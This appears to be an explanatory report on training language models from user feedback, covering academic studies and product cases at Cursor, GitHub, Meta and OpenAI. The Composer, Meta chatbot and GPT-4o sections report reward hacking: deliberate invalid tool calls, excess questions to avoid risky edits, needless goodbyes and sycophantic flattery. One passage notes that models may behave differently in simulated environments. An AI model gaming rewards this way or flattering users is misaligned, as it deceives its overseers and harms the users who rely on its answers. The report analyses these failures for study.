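AlpacaEval 2.0 uses a judge model to compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a reference model, and corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. IFEval uses a program to check whether a model followed instructions such as a word limit. The hard prompts cover programming, mathematics and logic. MMLU-Pro consists of multiple-choice questions that require knowledge and reasoning.

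Qwen3-8B improved on every test, though mostly by only a point or two. Qwen3-4B improved a lot on AlpacaEval but did worse on hard prompts. The researchers think the method works best when the model can already interpret follow-ups reliably, which fits the argument that feedback depends on stored knowledge.

The 14,000 conversations came from a filter that keeps about 3% of WildChat, selecting for signs of dissatisfaction or requests for changes. When the researchers used 14,000 random conversations instead, Qwen3-8B still improved on AlpacaEval, but by only 1.4 points rather than 2.6, and its score on hard prompts fell slightly below where it started.

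SDPO adapts to one person's taste much faster. In a separate experiment with a simulated user who wanted short, casual and simple answers, the trained model beat its earlier version 85% of the time after 50 exchanges. The same model, Qwen3-8B, played the user and judged the result, so the figure probably overstates how well the method works.

All of these comparisons are with the model before training. Kleine Buening and colleagues didn't test whether a critique written by another model would have produced the same scores as the user's message. Their results show that a model can learn from raw conversations, but not that it could only have learned these things from users.

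### Predicting how users will react

RLHI's rewrite method and SDPO both learn from the answer a user reacted to. A reward model trained on users' reactions can also score answers no user has seen, so an old log can influence training on new requests. Peng, Qi and colleagues built such a model from WildChat in *WILDREWARD* (2026).

The researchers had an open-weight OpenAI model sort users' follow-ups into five levels, from outright rejection to clear satisfaction. In a sample of 10,000, about 82% expressed no clear judgment and 1% were positive, so they looked for weaker signs of approval. They counted a relevant follow-up question as positive engagement. They also relabelled about 12,300 neutral cases as positive because the user had reacted well to a similar exchange within two turns. After dropping the remaining neutral cases, they had 186,000 instances, each with a conversation, a request,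 an answer and a label from 1 to 4.

Some of these labels are debatable. Liu and colleagues treat a request for missing information as a complaint, but Peng and colleagues may treat a similar question as a sign of interest. If the lawyer asks "And what happens if there's a data breach?", either reading could be right.

The reward model, WildReward, estimates how likely an answer is to earn a label above 1, above 2 and above 3. Its score is:

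score = 1 + P(label above 1) + P(label above 2) + P(label above 3)

Hypothetical probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 give a score of 2.6, between "the user corrected an error" (2) and "the user engaged" (3). Unlike a Bradley-Terry score, this score has an absolute meaning, so it can be compared across requests.

Peng and colleagues compared WildReward with eight conventional reward models, some nearly nine times its size. On a test where the worse answer has the more attractive style, the eight-billion-parameter version chose the better answer 69.7% of the time, against 62.8% for the best conventional model. It was also slightly ahead on factual correctness. It did worse than several of the conventional models at predicting which answer people prefer (62.5%, against 64.6% for the best), and it scored well below the leaders on RewardBench, a widely used general test.

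The researchers suggest that style does not easily sway WildReward's scores because real users complain about wordy answers that turn out to be wrong. That is plausible, and it would give user feedback an advantage over comparisons by annotators, who will never use the answers. But WildReward starts from Qwen3, a newer model than the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models behind most of its competitors, so the result may instead come from greater knowledge in its base model. Training Qwen3 on ordinary preference pairs would have separated the two explanations.

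A small number of bad labels also had a large effect. Users often complain when a model rightly refuses a dangerous request, and the researchers corrected about 572 such complaints, or 0.3% of the data. The correction raised how often the smaller version of WildReward favoured a proper refusal from 28.5% to 90.4%, but lowered how often it favoured a helpful answer to a harmless request from 97.0% to 72.0%. A company that trains on its users' complaints can therefore greatly change a model's safety behaviour with an amount of data small enough to overlook.

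### Taking the user out of the experiment

Jin and colleagues provide the clearest evidence on what users add, because they reran both versions of RLHI without the user's complaint or profile. In the rewriting version, the model answered each request again without seeing its earlier answer or the complaint. In the ranking version, the reward model scored the 64 answers without the user's profile.

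| Version and test | Before training | Trained without the user's part | Trained with it | Share of the gain that needed the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrites, judged as the user might | 32.5 | 46.3 | 52.0 | 29% |
| Rewrites, AlpacaEval 2.0 | 20.9 | 34.7 | 35.2 | 3% |
| Rewrites, Arena-Hard | 21.3 | 50.0 | 51.2 | 4% |
| Ranking, judged as the user might | 32.5 | 47.9 | 51.3 | 18% |
| Ranking, AlpacaEval 2.0 | 20.9 | 77.0 | 77.9 | 2% |
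| Ranking, Arena-Hard | 21.3 | 64.4 | 64.3 | None |

On the two general tests, users' feedback and profiles made almost no difference. They helped on the test of how well an answer suited a particular person, but most of the gain on that test came without them. The judge in that test used a profile of each user, which favours a model trained with such profiles. That is fair if the aim is to suit individuals, but it doesn't show that the model is better in general.

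In the ranking version, the model trained with profiles led the model trained without them by 0.9 points after AlpacaEval's correction for length. Before the correction, it led by about ten points, winning 83.4% of comparisons against 73.3% for the other model. Most of that larger lead probably came from longer answers, which would make sense because more of the profiled users wanted expansive answers than concise ones.

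In these controls, the model still trained on real users' requests, and a developer without users would have to get realistic requests from somewhere else. The table therefore measures the value of feedback and profiles, not the value of the whole log.

The complaints did help the model make better first attempts. On the opening request of a conversation, the model trained on rewrites won 57.0% of comparisons, almost ten points more than its control. On later turns, it led by only four points. It had apparently learned to anticipate what users would otherwise have had to ask for. For example, the first draft it gave the lawyer would already include the injury exception.

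Jin and colleagues also tested RLHI without its quality filter, and the result counts against the view that conversations are valuable in themselves. Training on unfiltered rewrites raised the win rate on the user-tailored test by only 2.5 points, compared with more than 20 with the filter. The control that ignored the users' complaints gained far more, 13.8 points, presumably with the filter in place, since it otherwise mirrored the full method. The filter relies on Athene-RM-8B, a conventional reward model trained on preference pairs, so much of RLHI's success depends on feedback someone had already collected in another way.

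The study's result on reasoning is even weaker evidence for user data. Training raised the model's average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%, but no real user took part. The researchers had no public log of people correcting difficult reasoning, so they used 10,000 wrong solutions to mathematics problems in which expert annotators had already marked each step as right or wrong. They turned the first step marked wrong in each solution into a chat message such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error." They also report no control in which the model simply tried the problems again, and such a control had produced most of the gain elsewhere.

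Peng and colleagues used WildReward to train the same Llama model on 20,000 requests from another dataset, then repeated the training with ArmoRM, a conventional reward model of the same size. The average score on six tests rose from 58.1 to 60.4 with ArmoRM and to 62.6 with WildReward. About half of WildReward's improvement was therefore possible without feedback from WildChat's users. The other half is the best result for user feedback in any of these studies, although WildReward's newer base model may again explain part of it. The model trained with ArmoRM scored higher on MMLU-Pro, the test closest to measuring stored knowledge.

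### When complaints made training worse

Liu and colleagues compared using users' complaints with ignoring them and having a better model answer the request. They trained two older open-weight models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate answers by GPT-4o-mini. In one run, GPT-4o-mini answered random requests from the logs. In another, it answered only requests that had drawn a complaint, without seeing the complaint. In a third, it saw the original answer and the complaint and wrote an improved version. Each run used 20,000 conversations.

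The table shows the results with WildChat. MT-Bench consists of 80 short two-part questions that people wrote for the benchmark, with answers scored out of 10. WildBench uses real requests, which are more than five times as long on average.

| Training data | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
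| Fresh answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Fresh answers to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Answers improved with the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

On the short questions, using the complaints added about half a point to both models' scores. For Vicuna, this was more than GPT-4o-mini's fresh answers had added, but most of Mistral's gain came from the fresh answers. On the long questions, both models did clearly worse when trained using the complaints than when trained on fresh answers, and Vicuna ended up below its starting score. With LMSYS-Chat-1M, using the complaints also hurt both models on long questions, though Mistral lost 7.5 points instead of about 20. On short questions, it helped Vicuna slightly but did not help Mistral.

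The researchers suggest an explanation that fits the lawyer's case. When users complain, they often ask for something their original request didn't mention. A model trained to meet such requests in advance learns to guess at unstated requirements. Guessing may help with a short, vague question, but it gets in the way when the user has written 500 words saying exactly what they want.

The researchers also tried a cruder method, training the models to favour answers that users had praised and avoid those that users had criticised. This did no better, as Vicuna's score hardly changed on MT-Bench and fell on WildBench.

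These results conflict less with RLHI's than they seem to. Liu and colleagues describe no filter for bad rewrites, and RLHI gained very little without one. They also trained by imitation, which Jin and colleagues found less effective than training on pairs. In both studies, fresh answers to users' requests produced most of the improvement, and complaints helped only under favourable conditions.

### Whether the judges notice a good correction

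Nearly all of these results rely on a model to judge the answers, and a model may miss errors that a user caught. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* argues this in a direct reply to Liu and colleagues. The researchers had a model revise faulty answers with and without the user's feedback, then checked whether each revision fixed the problem.

In one set of tests, the researchers planted the faults themselves. For example, they removed the condition from a database instruction to delete inactive accounts, so that it would delete every account. Gemini 3 Flash, a large model, repaired 86.3% of the planted faults on its own and 95.6% with feedback. The smaller Qwen3-8B repaired 42.7% on its own and 77.9% with feedback. With real complaints from chat logs, feedback raised Gemini's success rate from 70% to 89% and Qwen's from 26% to 53%.

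The researchers then picked out the cases where only the revision with feedback had solved the problem. When the feedback was a real complaint, a stronger judge model preferred that revision just 34% of the time if the larger model had written it, and 54% if the smaller one had. This suggests that Liu and colleagues' judges, and perhaps those in the other studies, underestimated how much user feedback helped.

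The evidence is solid for planted faults, where the automatic check agreed well with human reviewers. For real complaints, agreement was only 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The check also measures whether a revision addressed the complaint, which favors a model that has read the complaint. The experiment tests whether a model can use feedback to revise its current answer, not whether training on that feedback improves later answers, and a model that fixes the lawyer's clause can still learn the wrong lesson from it.

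### Separating corrections from preferences

*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, August 2026) presents SLIFT, a method for choosing the right lesson from user feedback. SLIFT splits each message into separate points and sorts them by how they relate to the original request. Suppose the lawyer writes: "You can't cap injury claims here. Set the cap at 150% of annual fees. And draft a cover email."

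- **Fix.** Every valid answer to the request would have to satisfy this point. The injury exception qualifies, because English law requires it.
- **Spec.** The point is compatible with the request, but a valid answer could do without it. The 150% figure belongs here if the lawyer hadn't mentioned it before.
- **Null.** The point says nothing reliable about the first answer. The cover email is a new task.

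SLIFT applies a version of SDPO only to the fixes, so that they become part of the model's normal behaviour. It uses the optional points to train a second component, which either leaves each finished answer unchanged or suggests a refinement. The rest has no effect on training.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 15,000 examples from WildReward's dataset and compared SLIFT with simpler methods.

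| Training method | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.6 | 44.5 | 62.3 |
| Imitation of rewritten answers | 81.8 | 43.4 | 61.7 |
| DPO on rewritten answers | 82.0 | 43.8 | 61.9 |
| SDPO | 79.8 | 41.8 | 60.5 |
| SLIFT, fixes only | 84.4 | 47.0 | 62.2 |
| SLIFT, complete | 86.4 | 47.7 | 62.2 |

Every method that treated the user's message as a single lesson made the model worse. SLIFT improved it, and most of the gain on AlpacaEval came from the fixes alone. Results were similar for Ministral3-14B, a larger model. When the researchers trained the fixes and the optional points together as normal behaviour, Qwen3-8B's scores on IFEval and AlpacaEval returned almost to their starting levels, which suggests that optional preferences can cancel out what a model learns from real corrections.

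The table also contradicts Kleine Buening and colleagues, who found that SDPO improved the same model. The two teams used different selections from WildChat, and Li and colleagues trained a small add-on to the model's weights instead of the weights themselves. Researchers also tend to tune their own method more carefully than a competitor's. Whatever the reason, SDPO's gain of two or three points isn't very dependable, since another team measured a loss.

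A model estimated that about half of the first follow-ups in this real-user data were relevant, specific and clear enough to act on, compared with 97% of follow-ups from a simulated user. Studies that rely on simulated users, including RLHI's reasoning test, may therefore make learning from conversations look easier than it is.

A fix is a requirement that the model could have worked out from the request, so the user mostly shows the model what it overlooked. That is useful, but a careful reviewer or a better model could often do the same. By contrast, only the user could have supplied the 150% figure, and SLIFT is designed to keep it out of the model's normal behaviour.

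### Small models and old logs

The measured benefit of user feedback on general tests is modest, ranging from nothing to about two points more than the alternatives achieved. Feedback had a larger effect on how well answers suit individuals. Scores on MMLU-Pro rarely moved by more than a point in either direction, so there is little sign that ordinary conversations add much knowledge. No team gave the untrained model hundreds of attempts at each problem, so the results can't show whether feedback created any new ability.

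All the trained models had between 4 and 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the roughly one trillion in Kimi K2.5, the base for Cursor's Composer. The effect of this training on a much larger model is hard to predict. Such a model would interpret complaints better, which should help, but it would also make fewer mistakes that an ordinary user could catch. In the experiments with revised answers, the larger model gained less from feedback than the smaller one. For a much larger model, the benefit might depend on whether users know something the model doesn't.

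The measured benefit would probably be larger with newer logs. The complaints in WildChat are about answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and today's small models can beat many of those answers. When Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to imitate the logged answers, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9.

Peng and colleagues found that the average score rose by only 0.5 points when WildReward scored answers that Llama had written before training began, but by 4.5 points when it scored new answers as training went on. Experiments on a fixed log don't capture this advantage of having users who react to the current model. But the new answers were scored by a reward model rather than by people, so a developer can get some of the same benefit without live users.

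The number of users in a log also matters. With the same amount of data, Jin and colleagues got better results from 1,268 users than from 10, and Peng and colleagues got a better reward model from ten times as many users. A large product therefore has an advantage beyond the amount of data it collects, although nobody has shown that the benefit continues from thousands of users to hundreds of millions.

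Nadella's argument is about skilled employees who correct a model as they work. The largest gap in the evidence is that WildChat's users were instead members of the public trying a free chatbot. The log also doesn't record what they did with the answers. These experiments therefore would not have shown whether ten thousand solicitors' edits contain know-how that a model can't get elsewhere.

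## What happened when products trained on their users' behaviour

Cursor can see much of what WildChat leaves out, because its users are programmers at work and its editor records what they do with the model's code after they accept it. The company retrains its models on these reactions several times a day. Cursor, Meta and Alibaba's shopping site Taobao have published results from products that learn from users. GitHub has published comparable figures for models it trained differently.

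The best of this evidence comes from A/B tests, in which a company randomly gives some users a new version of a model and others the old one, then compares how the two groups behave. If the groups are large, any clear difference almost certainly comes from the new version. The test doesn't show which part of the new version caused it unless the versions differ in only one respect.

### Teaching Cursor Tab when to stay silent

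Cursor Tab is a small, fast model that predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing Tab. Cursor engineers Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain write in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the model runs whenever someone types a character or moves the cursor, which adds up to more than 400 million requests a day.

Often no model could know what the programmer is about to do, and a wrong guess is distracting, so Tab also has to decide when to show nothing. GitHub Copilot handled this in 2022 with a separate filter, which estimated a score from 11 features of the situation and blocked any suggestion that scored below 15%. Cursor built the decision into the model's reward instead. In a simplified version of its rule, Tab gets 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for staying silent. If the programmer will accept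 with probability p, the average reward for showing the suggestion is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The average reward for a suggestion is therefore positive only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. It is 0.15 when the chance is 40% and −0.15 when it is 10%. Cursor can make Tab suggest more or less often by changing the rewards for accepted and rejected suggestions. Rewards of 0.5 and −0.5, for example, would raise the threshold to 50%. The real rule also takes account of the suggestion's length and the option to jump to another place in the code.

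Cursor trains Tab without giving it the probability that a user will accept a suggestion. The model's behaviour is slightly random, and reinforcement learning adjusts it according to the rewards. The calculation behind these adjustments is correct only for actions chosen by the current version of the model, so Cursor needs data from that version, known as on-policy data.

Suppose Tab keeps proposing a line of logging code that programmers reject. After one update, it proposes the line much less often, perhaps only where the line belongs. The old records still contain the earlier rejections, so training on them again would suppress the line even where programmers want it. Cursor avoids this by releasing the updated model and collecting new reactions, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours. At 400 million requests a day, about 25 to 33 million arrive in that time.

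The resulting model makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and has a 28% higher acceptance rate, which implies that the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). If programmers used to accept 30 suggestions out of every 100, they would now see 79, accept 30 and reject 49 instead of 70. These figures suggest that Tab mostly learned when not to make a suggestion. Programmers may value that a great deal, but it is different from learning to write better code. Cursor doesn't say whether it compared the two models in an A/B test.

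### Similar figures from GitHub

GitHub Copilot's next edit suggestions do much the same job as Tab. GitHub released three new versions of the model behind them in 2025 and tested each against the one then in use. The last column below multiplies the two published changes, as for Tab.

| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Implied number accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | −21% | +28% | +1% |
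| Copilot, April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| Copilot, May | −18.8% | +23.2% | No change |
| Copilot, November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

The May and November releases made nearly the same trade-off as Tab, but GitHub describes a different training process. It first trained a model on pull requests, the finished changes that programmers submit for review. That model was too cautious and did worse than an ordinary language model, because a finished change doesn't show the order of the edits or when no suggestion should be made. GitHub then recorded volunteers inside the company as they edited code. After training on those sessions, it used reinforcement learning with a large reasoning model as the judge.

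So GitHub needed a record of people working, but it didn't need millions of live reactions a day. A small set of carefully chosen sessions produced better models than a larger, less selective one. This is good but not conclusive evidence that substitutes can replace users' feedback, because the two companies started from different models and may count suggestions differently. GitHub also relied on users to test its models. It tried nearly thirty candidates between May and November 2025 before one did well enough in A/B tests to replace the May release.

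Acceptance rate is also easy to raise without helping users. Cognition's *Windsurf Tab v2* notes that a model could do so by making only obvious suggestions, perhaps once an hour. For its code editor, Windsurf, Cognition kept the frequency of suggestions constant and tried to make each one save more typing. The new model wrote 54% more characters per prediction at the same acceptance rate. Cognition credits both reinforcement learning and a cleaner prompt, so the figure doesn't isolate what users contributed.

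GitHub had run into the same problem with Copilot's older completion feature. In *The road to better completions*, GitHub admits that aiming for the highest acceptance rate could favour short, simple suggestions. It now also counts the characters that programmers accept and keep, and reports a 20% increase. An early attempt at reinforcement learning had instead produced long suggestions padded with comments, and GitHub had to add a penalty for those.

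### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, takes on whole tasks and may edit many files before the programmer reacts. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor trains it on live use. Each cycle begins with billions of tokens from sessions with the current model. Software turns users' reactions into rewards, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights. Cursor then tests the new version for unexpected damage and releases it if it passes. A cycle takes about five hours, so users may use several versions in one day.

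In Cursor's A/B test with Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. If these are relative changes and programmers previously kept 80 edits out of 100, they would now keep about 82. That is a small gain, but Cursor could repeat the training many times. Cursor gives no group sizes or margins of error. Composer also responded 10.3% faster in the same test, which may explain some of the drop in complaints.

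Large batches are necessary because each user reaction is a very noisy measure of quality. In a simulation, the model can try the same task 16 or 128 times and the algorithm can compare the attempts, but a real user's request gets only one attempt. A bad reaction may mean that the model did poorly, that the task was hard, or that the programmer changed the plan.

Suppose programmers keep 80% of a model's edits, and a change to the model raises that share to 82%. Random variation typically shifts the measured share by about four points in a sample of 100 edits, which would hide the improvement, but by only about 0.4 points in a sample of 10,000, which would reveal it. A start-up with a few hundred users would take a long time to collect 10,000 edits, and by then its model would probably have changed.

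Cursor accepts this inefficiency because users are harder to simulate than computers. A company can copy a programmer's files, terminal and software tools quite faithfully, but not so easily a person who gives vague instructions and notices halfway through that the agent has misunderstood them. A model that plays the user will get some of this wrong, and Composer would then learn to suit the simulated user rather than real ones. Cassano adds on Sequoia Capital's podcast that models can sometimes detect that an environment is simulated and behave differently in it.

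But live training has drawbacks that simulation doesn't. Processors sit idle until users respond, and a failed experiment wastes a customer's time as well as the company's. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which runs part of Composer's training infrastructure, calls live training a "cherry on top" of the rest. Cassano hopes it will one day make a big contribution.

Agents that work for longer will also slow the cycle. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but a programmer who gives an agent half a day's work may not react for hours. Jackson and colleagues expect the feedback to be rarer but clearer, because the user will judge a complete result.

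### Broken tool calls and too many questions

Composer twice found ways to avoid bad scores without doing better work. The first involved tool calls, the commands an agent uses to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any session that contained an invalid tool call, presumably because it looked like a technical fault. Composer learned to make invalid calls on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task. If a real attempt would have scored −0.5 on average, an invalid call raised the score to 0. Cursor fixed this by keeping those sessions and treating the invalid calls as bad behaviour.

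The second case was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. It learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never discouraged further questions, and the share of responses with edits began to fall steeply. Cursor noticed this through its monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the share.

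Tab's reward rule also gives zero for making no suggestion and less than zero for a bad one. This is meant to keep Tab from making bad suggestions, and a programmer who sees no suggestion can keep typing. But an agent that avoids a task it has accepted leaves the programmer with nothing, so a zero reward for doing nothing can be a loophole.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users who need the work done will object. The researchers treat each attempt to cheat as a bug report on the training system. The argument holds if users notice the problem and the reward counts their objections. In the second case, it was Cursor's monitoring that caught the problem, and a model that asked slightly too many questions might have gone unnoticed for much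 longer.

### What heart reactions taught Meta's chatbot

Meta ran the cleanest published test of users' reactions as a training signal, described in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The signal was the heart that people can attach to a reply from the Meta AI chatbot. Only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart. The researchers chose hearts because new users who gave more of them were more likely to still be active in their second week.

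Meta trained a reward model on a million chatbot replies, of which 100,000 had received hearts from users, to predict whether a reply would get one. The model would rank a reply with a heart above one without about 85% of the time. Its average score also had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in heart reactions across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, so Meta could use it to check a new version before release.

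The researchers then trained three versions of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. All three used the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, and differed only in how much weight they gave to hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

| Version | Weight on hearts | Hearts per million replies | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
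| Baseline | 0 | 1,000 | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | 1,097 | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | 1,280 | 1.28 | 2.8% |

Training on users' reactions changed how users behaved. The 28% increase is far too large to be chance, but the moderate version's 9.7% could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 19%. Since the three versions were otherwise alike, the hearts must have caused the difference.

The gains came mostly from role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but they were hardly longer. The reward model was poor at distinguishing true statements from false ones, and Han and colleagues expected it to help only with tone and style.

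Helpfulness fell by about 16% in the aggressive version, as measured by a reward model trained on paid annotators' preferences. Some decline was likely, because the model was now also being trained for another goal. On a set of difficult prompts, unsafe replies rose slightly in both versions trained on hearts, from 11.4% to nearly 13%.

The "bye" column shows reward hacking. People often give a heart as they leave, so replies that include "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. The aggressive version learned to say goodbye when nobody was leaving, in some conversations at every turn. Both versions of Meta's chatbot trained on hearts also learned to ask too few follow-up questions, about half as many as the baseline, because a question rarely earned a heart. Composer had the opposite problem and learned to ask too many questions, because asking one avoided a penalty.

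### Fifteen versions of a chat character

Meta took more care with users' reactions in a second product, the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained 15 versions of the model behind these characters. Meta released eight of them from the public launch in July 2024 to April 2025, and tested each of the eight for seven days against the version it would replace.

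Seven of the eight increased engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth, meaning how regularly people used the characters during the week, and 19.4% in depth, meaning how much people used them when they did. Training doesn't account for all of the increase, because Meta also let the characters create pictures, which alone increased breadth by 1.7% when the feature was introduced.

Users supplied the conversations, but mostly not the judgments. Paid annotators compared alternative replies to sampled conversations, and their preferences were the main source of reward. The researchers also trained models to predict whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation within ten minutes, but used these only to help choose examples for imitation. They considered them unsafe for direct reinforcement learning, for reasons that would apply to many other products:

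- **Timing.** People rarely reward a clarifying question. They wait for the final answer, so a model trained on thumbs-up learns to prefer long answers to questions.
- **Endings.** Thumbs-up often arrive at the end of a chat, along with thanks and compliments, and so can teach flattery of the kind that made OpenAI withdraw a ChatGPT update in 2025.
- **Type of conversation.** Some uses, such as romantic role-play, attract a different share of positive reactions from others. The reward model can score the type of conversation instead of the reply.
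- **Earlier mood.** A user who was already happy may reward an ordinary reply.

Other reactions are just as easy to misread. In *Worlds to Dream, Stories to Live*, an account of three years with the role-play chatbot Talkie, the Chinese company MiniMax reports that users press "regenerate" mostly at turning points in a story, such as a confession, because they want to perfect the moment. A developer who counted every press as a complaint would penalise the scenes that users care about most.

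Annotators' judgments didn't fully protect Meta from reward hacking either. Before releasing version 12, the researchers used their reward models to compare its replies with those of the previous version. The reward model based on users' conversations scored the new replies higher 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50–65%, while one based on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. With real users, breadth didn't change and depth fell by 2.9%. The characters had also begun to use far more emojis. Nie and colleagues now treat any result above 65% as a warning that the model has learned to score well on the reward model rather than to please people.

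In their most useful test of the value of user data, the researchers trained two copies of the same model, one on prompts from conversations with the latest version and the other on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. The copy trained on recent prompts did better by 10.6% in depth and 1.6% in breadth. Taobao got a similar result with a language model that suggests searches on its home page. In a ten-day A/B test described in *AIGQ* (2026), daily training on users' clicks raised the share of suggestions that people clicked.

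Both results favour companies with a steady supply of users over those with an old archive. In Meta's case, though, the advantage came from recent conversations, and most of the judgments still came from paid annotators and reward models.

### Fit to the product, or general ability

All these companies measured success inside their own products. More hearts or longer chats show that a model suits its users better, but not that it can do anything new. On a test of difficult mathematics, the seventh version of Meta's character model scored 50.5%, while the standard Llama model of the same size scored 68.0%. On a programming test, they scored 66.6% and 86.0% respectively. The losses came from specialising in chat, and people who want a witty companion may never notice them. Public users' behaviour can't have caused them, because that version predates the public launch.

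Composer's result is closer to a measure of ability, because code that stays in a project has usually had some chance to fail. But a model can also improve this result by attempting only safe edits, as Composer did when it asked questions to avoid risky ones. Cursor doesn't report how many edits each group received, so nobody outside the company can rule this out.

Cursor's users also resemble Nadella's skilled employees more closely than any others in this evidence, but live training reduces each of their reactions to a score. Suppose a programmer rewrites ten lines because a software library mishandles dates before 1970. The score records that the model's edit didn't last, but not why. Cursor could also train on the programmer's rewritten code directly, but the published A/B results don't show what that would add.

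Augment, another maker of coding assistants, has published figures that help compare user behaviour with other sources of improvement. *Reinforcement learning from developer behaviors* (Dong, 2024) reported that training on the way programmers work improved the company's code completion model as much as doubling the model's size. The training data came from the company's own staff and from volunteers. *Context beats modeling* (Shen and Agrawal, 2025) ranked successive changes by how much they improved the model's score on an internal test of predicting the exact code a programmer wrote.

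| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| Better selection of training data | +0.2% |
| Better division of code for retrieval | +0.4% |
| Training on programmers' behaviour | +1.3% |
| Better base model | +1.5% |
| Showing the model the programmer's recent edits | +2.6% |

In Augment's test, training on behaviour helped about as much as a better base model did. The largest gain came from including the programmer's latest edits, such as a renamed variable, in the model's prompt. This also uses interaction data, but a company can do it during the session without training on anyone's edits or keeping them afterwards. The order in which Augment made the changes may have affected the size of each gain, and one company's test is a narrow basis for a general ranking.

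None of the published A/B tests shows how much of the gain would remain if the company replaced users' reactions with another source of feedback, a question Jin and colleagues' controls addressed with public logs. Meta's heart experiment comes closest to isolating the users' contribution, but its baseline left the hearts out without replacing them. A fairer baseline would have received the same amount of extra training towards a cheerful tone from an AI judge. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an attempt to copy Tab's method without enough real users. The team had a DeepSeek model score the suggestions instead, and a small model's average rose from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10. But DeepSeek also graded the final test, so the result may show only that the small model learned to write suggestions that DeepSeek scores highly.

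The companies also chose which results to publish, and several of these accounts advertise a product or invite engineers to apply for jobs. GitHub's table lists three successful releases and none of the nearly thirty candidates that failed in between. When a company tests many versions and releases the best, that version's figures probably include some luck and may shrink in later use. GitHub also justified training on its customers' sessions by saying that training on Microsoft employees' interactions had raised acceptance rates in several languages, but it gave no figures. Meta, to its credit, did describe version 12 and the chatbot that kept saying goodbye.

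## When users approve of bad answers

In a test, Meta caught its chatbot's habit of saying goodbye, but OpenAI released a model with a related fault to everyone who used ChatGPT, about 500 million people a week at the time. An update to GPT-4o in April 2025 made the model flatter people, confirm their doubts, feed their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. This behaviour is called sycophancy, a model's tendency to please or agree with the user even when this makes its answers less accurate or harms the user's interests.

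User approval is probably a good guide to quality when a programmer has run the model's code or a lawyer has read the liability clause it drafted. But a café owner who asked for the same clause might thank the model for a faulty draft and sign it without noticing the mistake.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models with several rewards, which reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company believed that together they weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

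A hypothetical example shows how the weights can determine which answer training favors. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs reward gives them 0.3 and 0.9. If the thumbs reward counts half as much as the main one, the honest answer scores 1.15 and the flattering one 1.05. If the two rewards count equally, the flattering answer scores higher, 1.5 to 1.3, and training makes flattery more common.

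The update generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests the company used to decide on a release tracked sycophancy. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, though they worried more about tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the users' reactions and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

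The A/B test was a poor check for this fault because it measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage. A model that has learned to win approval will do well on such a test even if its answers have become worse in other ways.

OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it had seen enough to change the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily.

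OpenAI also committed to blocking releases over behavioural problems even when A/B tests look good, testing for sycophancy before release, and taking testers' impressions more seriously. For GPT-5, it scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. It still learns from users. GPT-5 has a router that decides whether a fast model or a slower reasoning model should answer, and OpenAI trains the router on when users switch models, which responses they prefer, and measured correctness.

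Neither of OpenAI's accounts describes a version trained without the thumbs data, so blaming the ratings relies on the company's judgment. Meta's controlled test of heart reactions is better evidence of cause.

### Manipulating the few who can be manipulated

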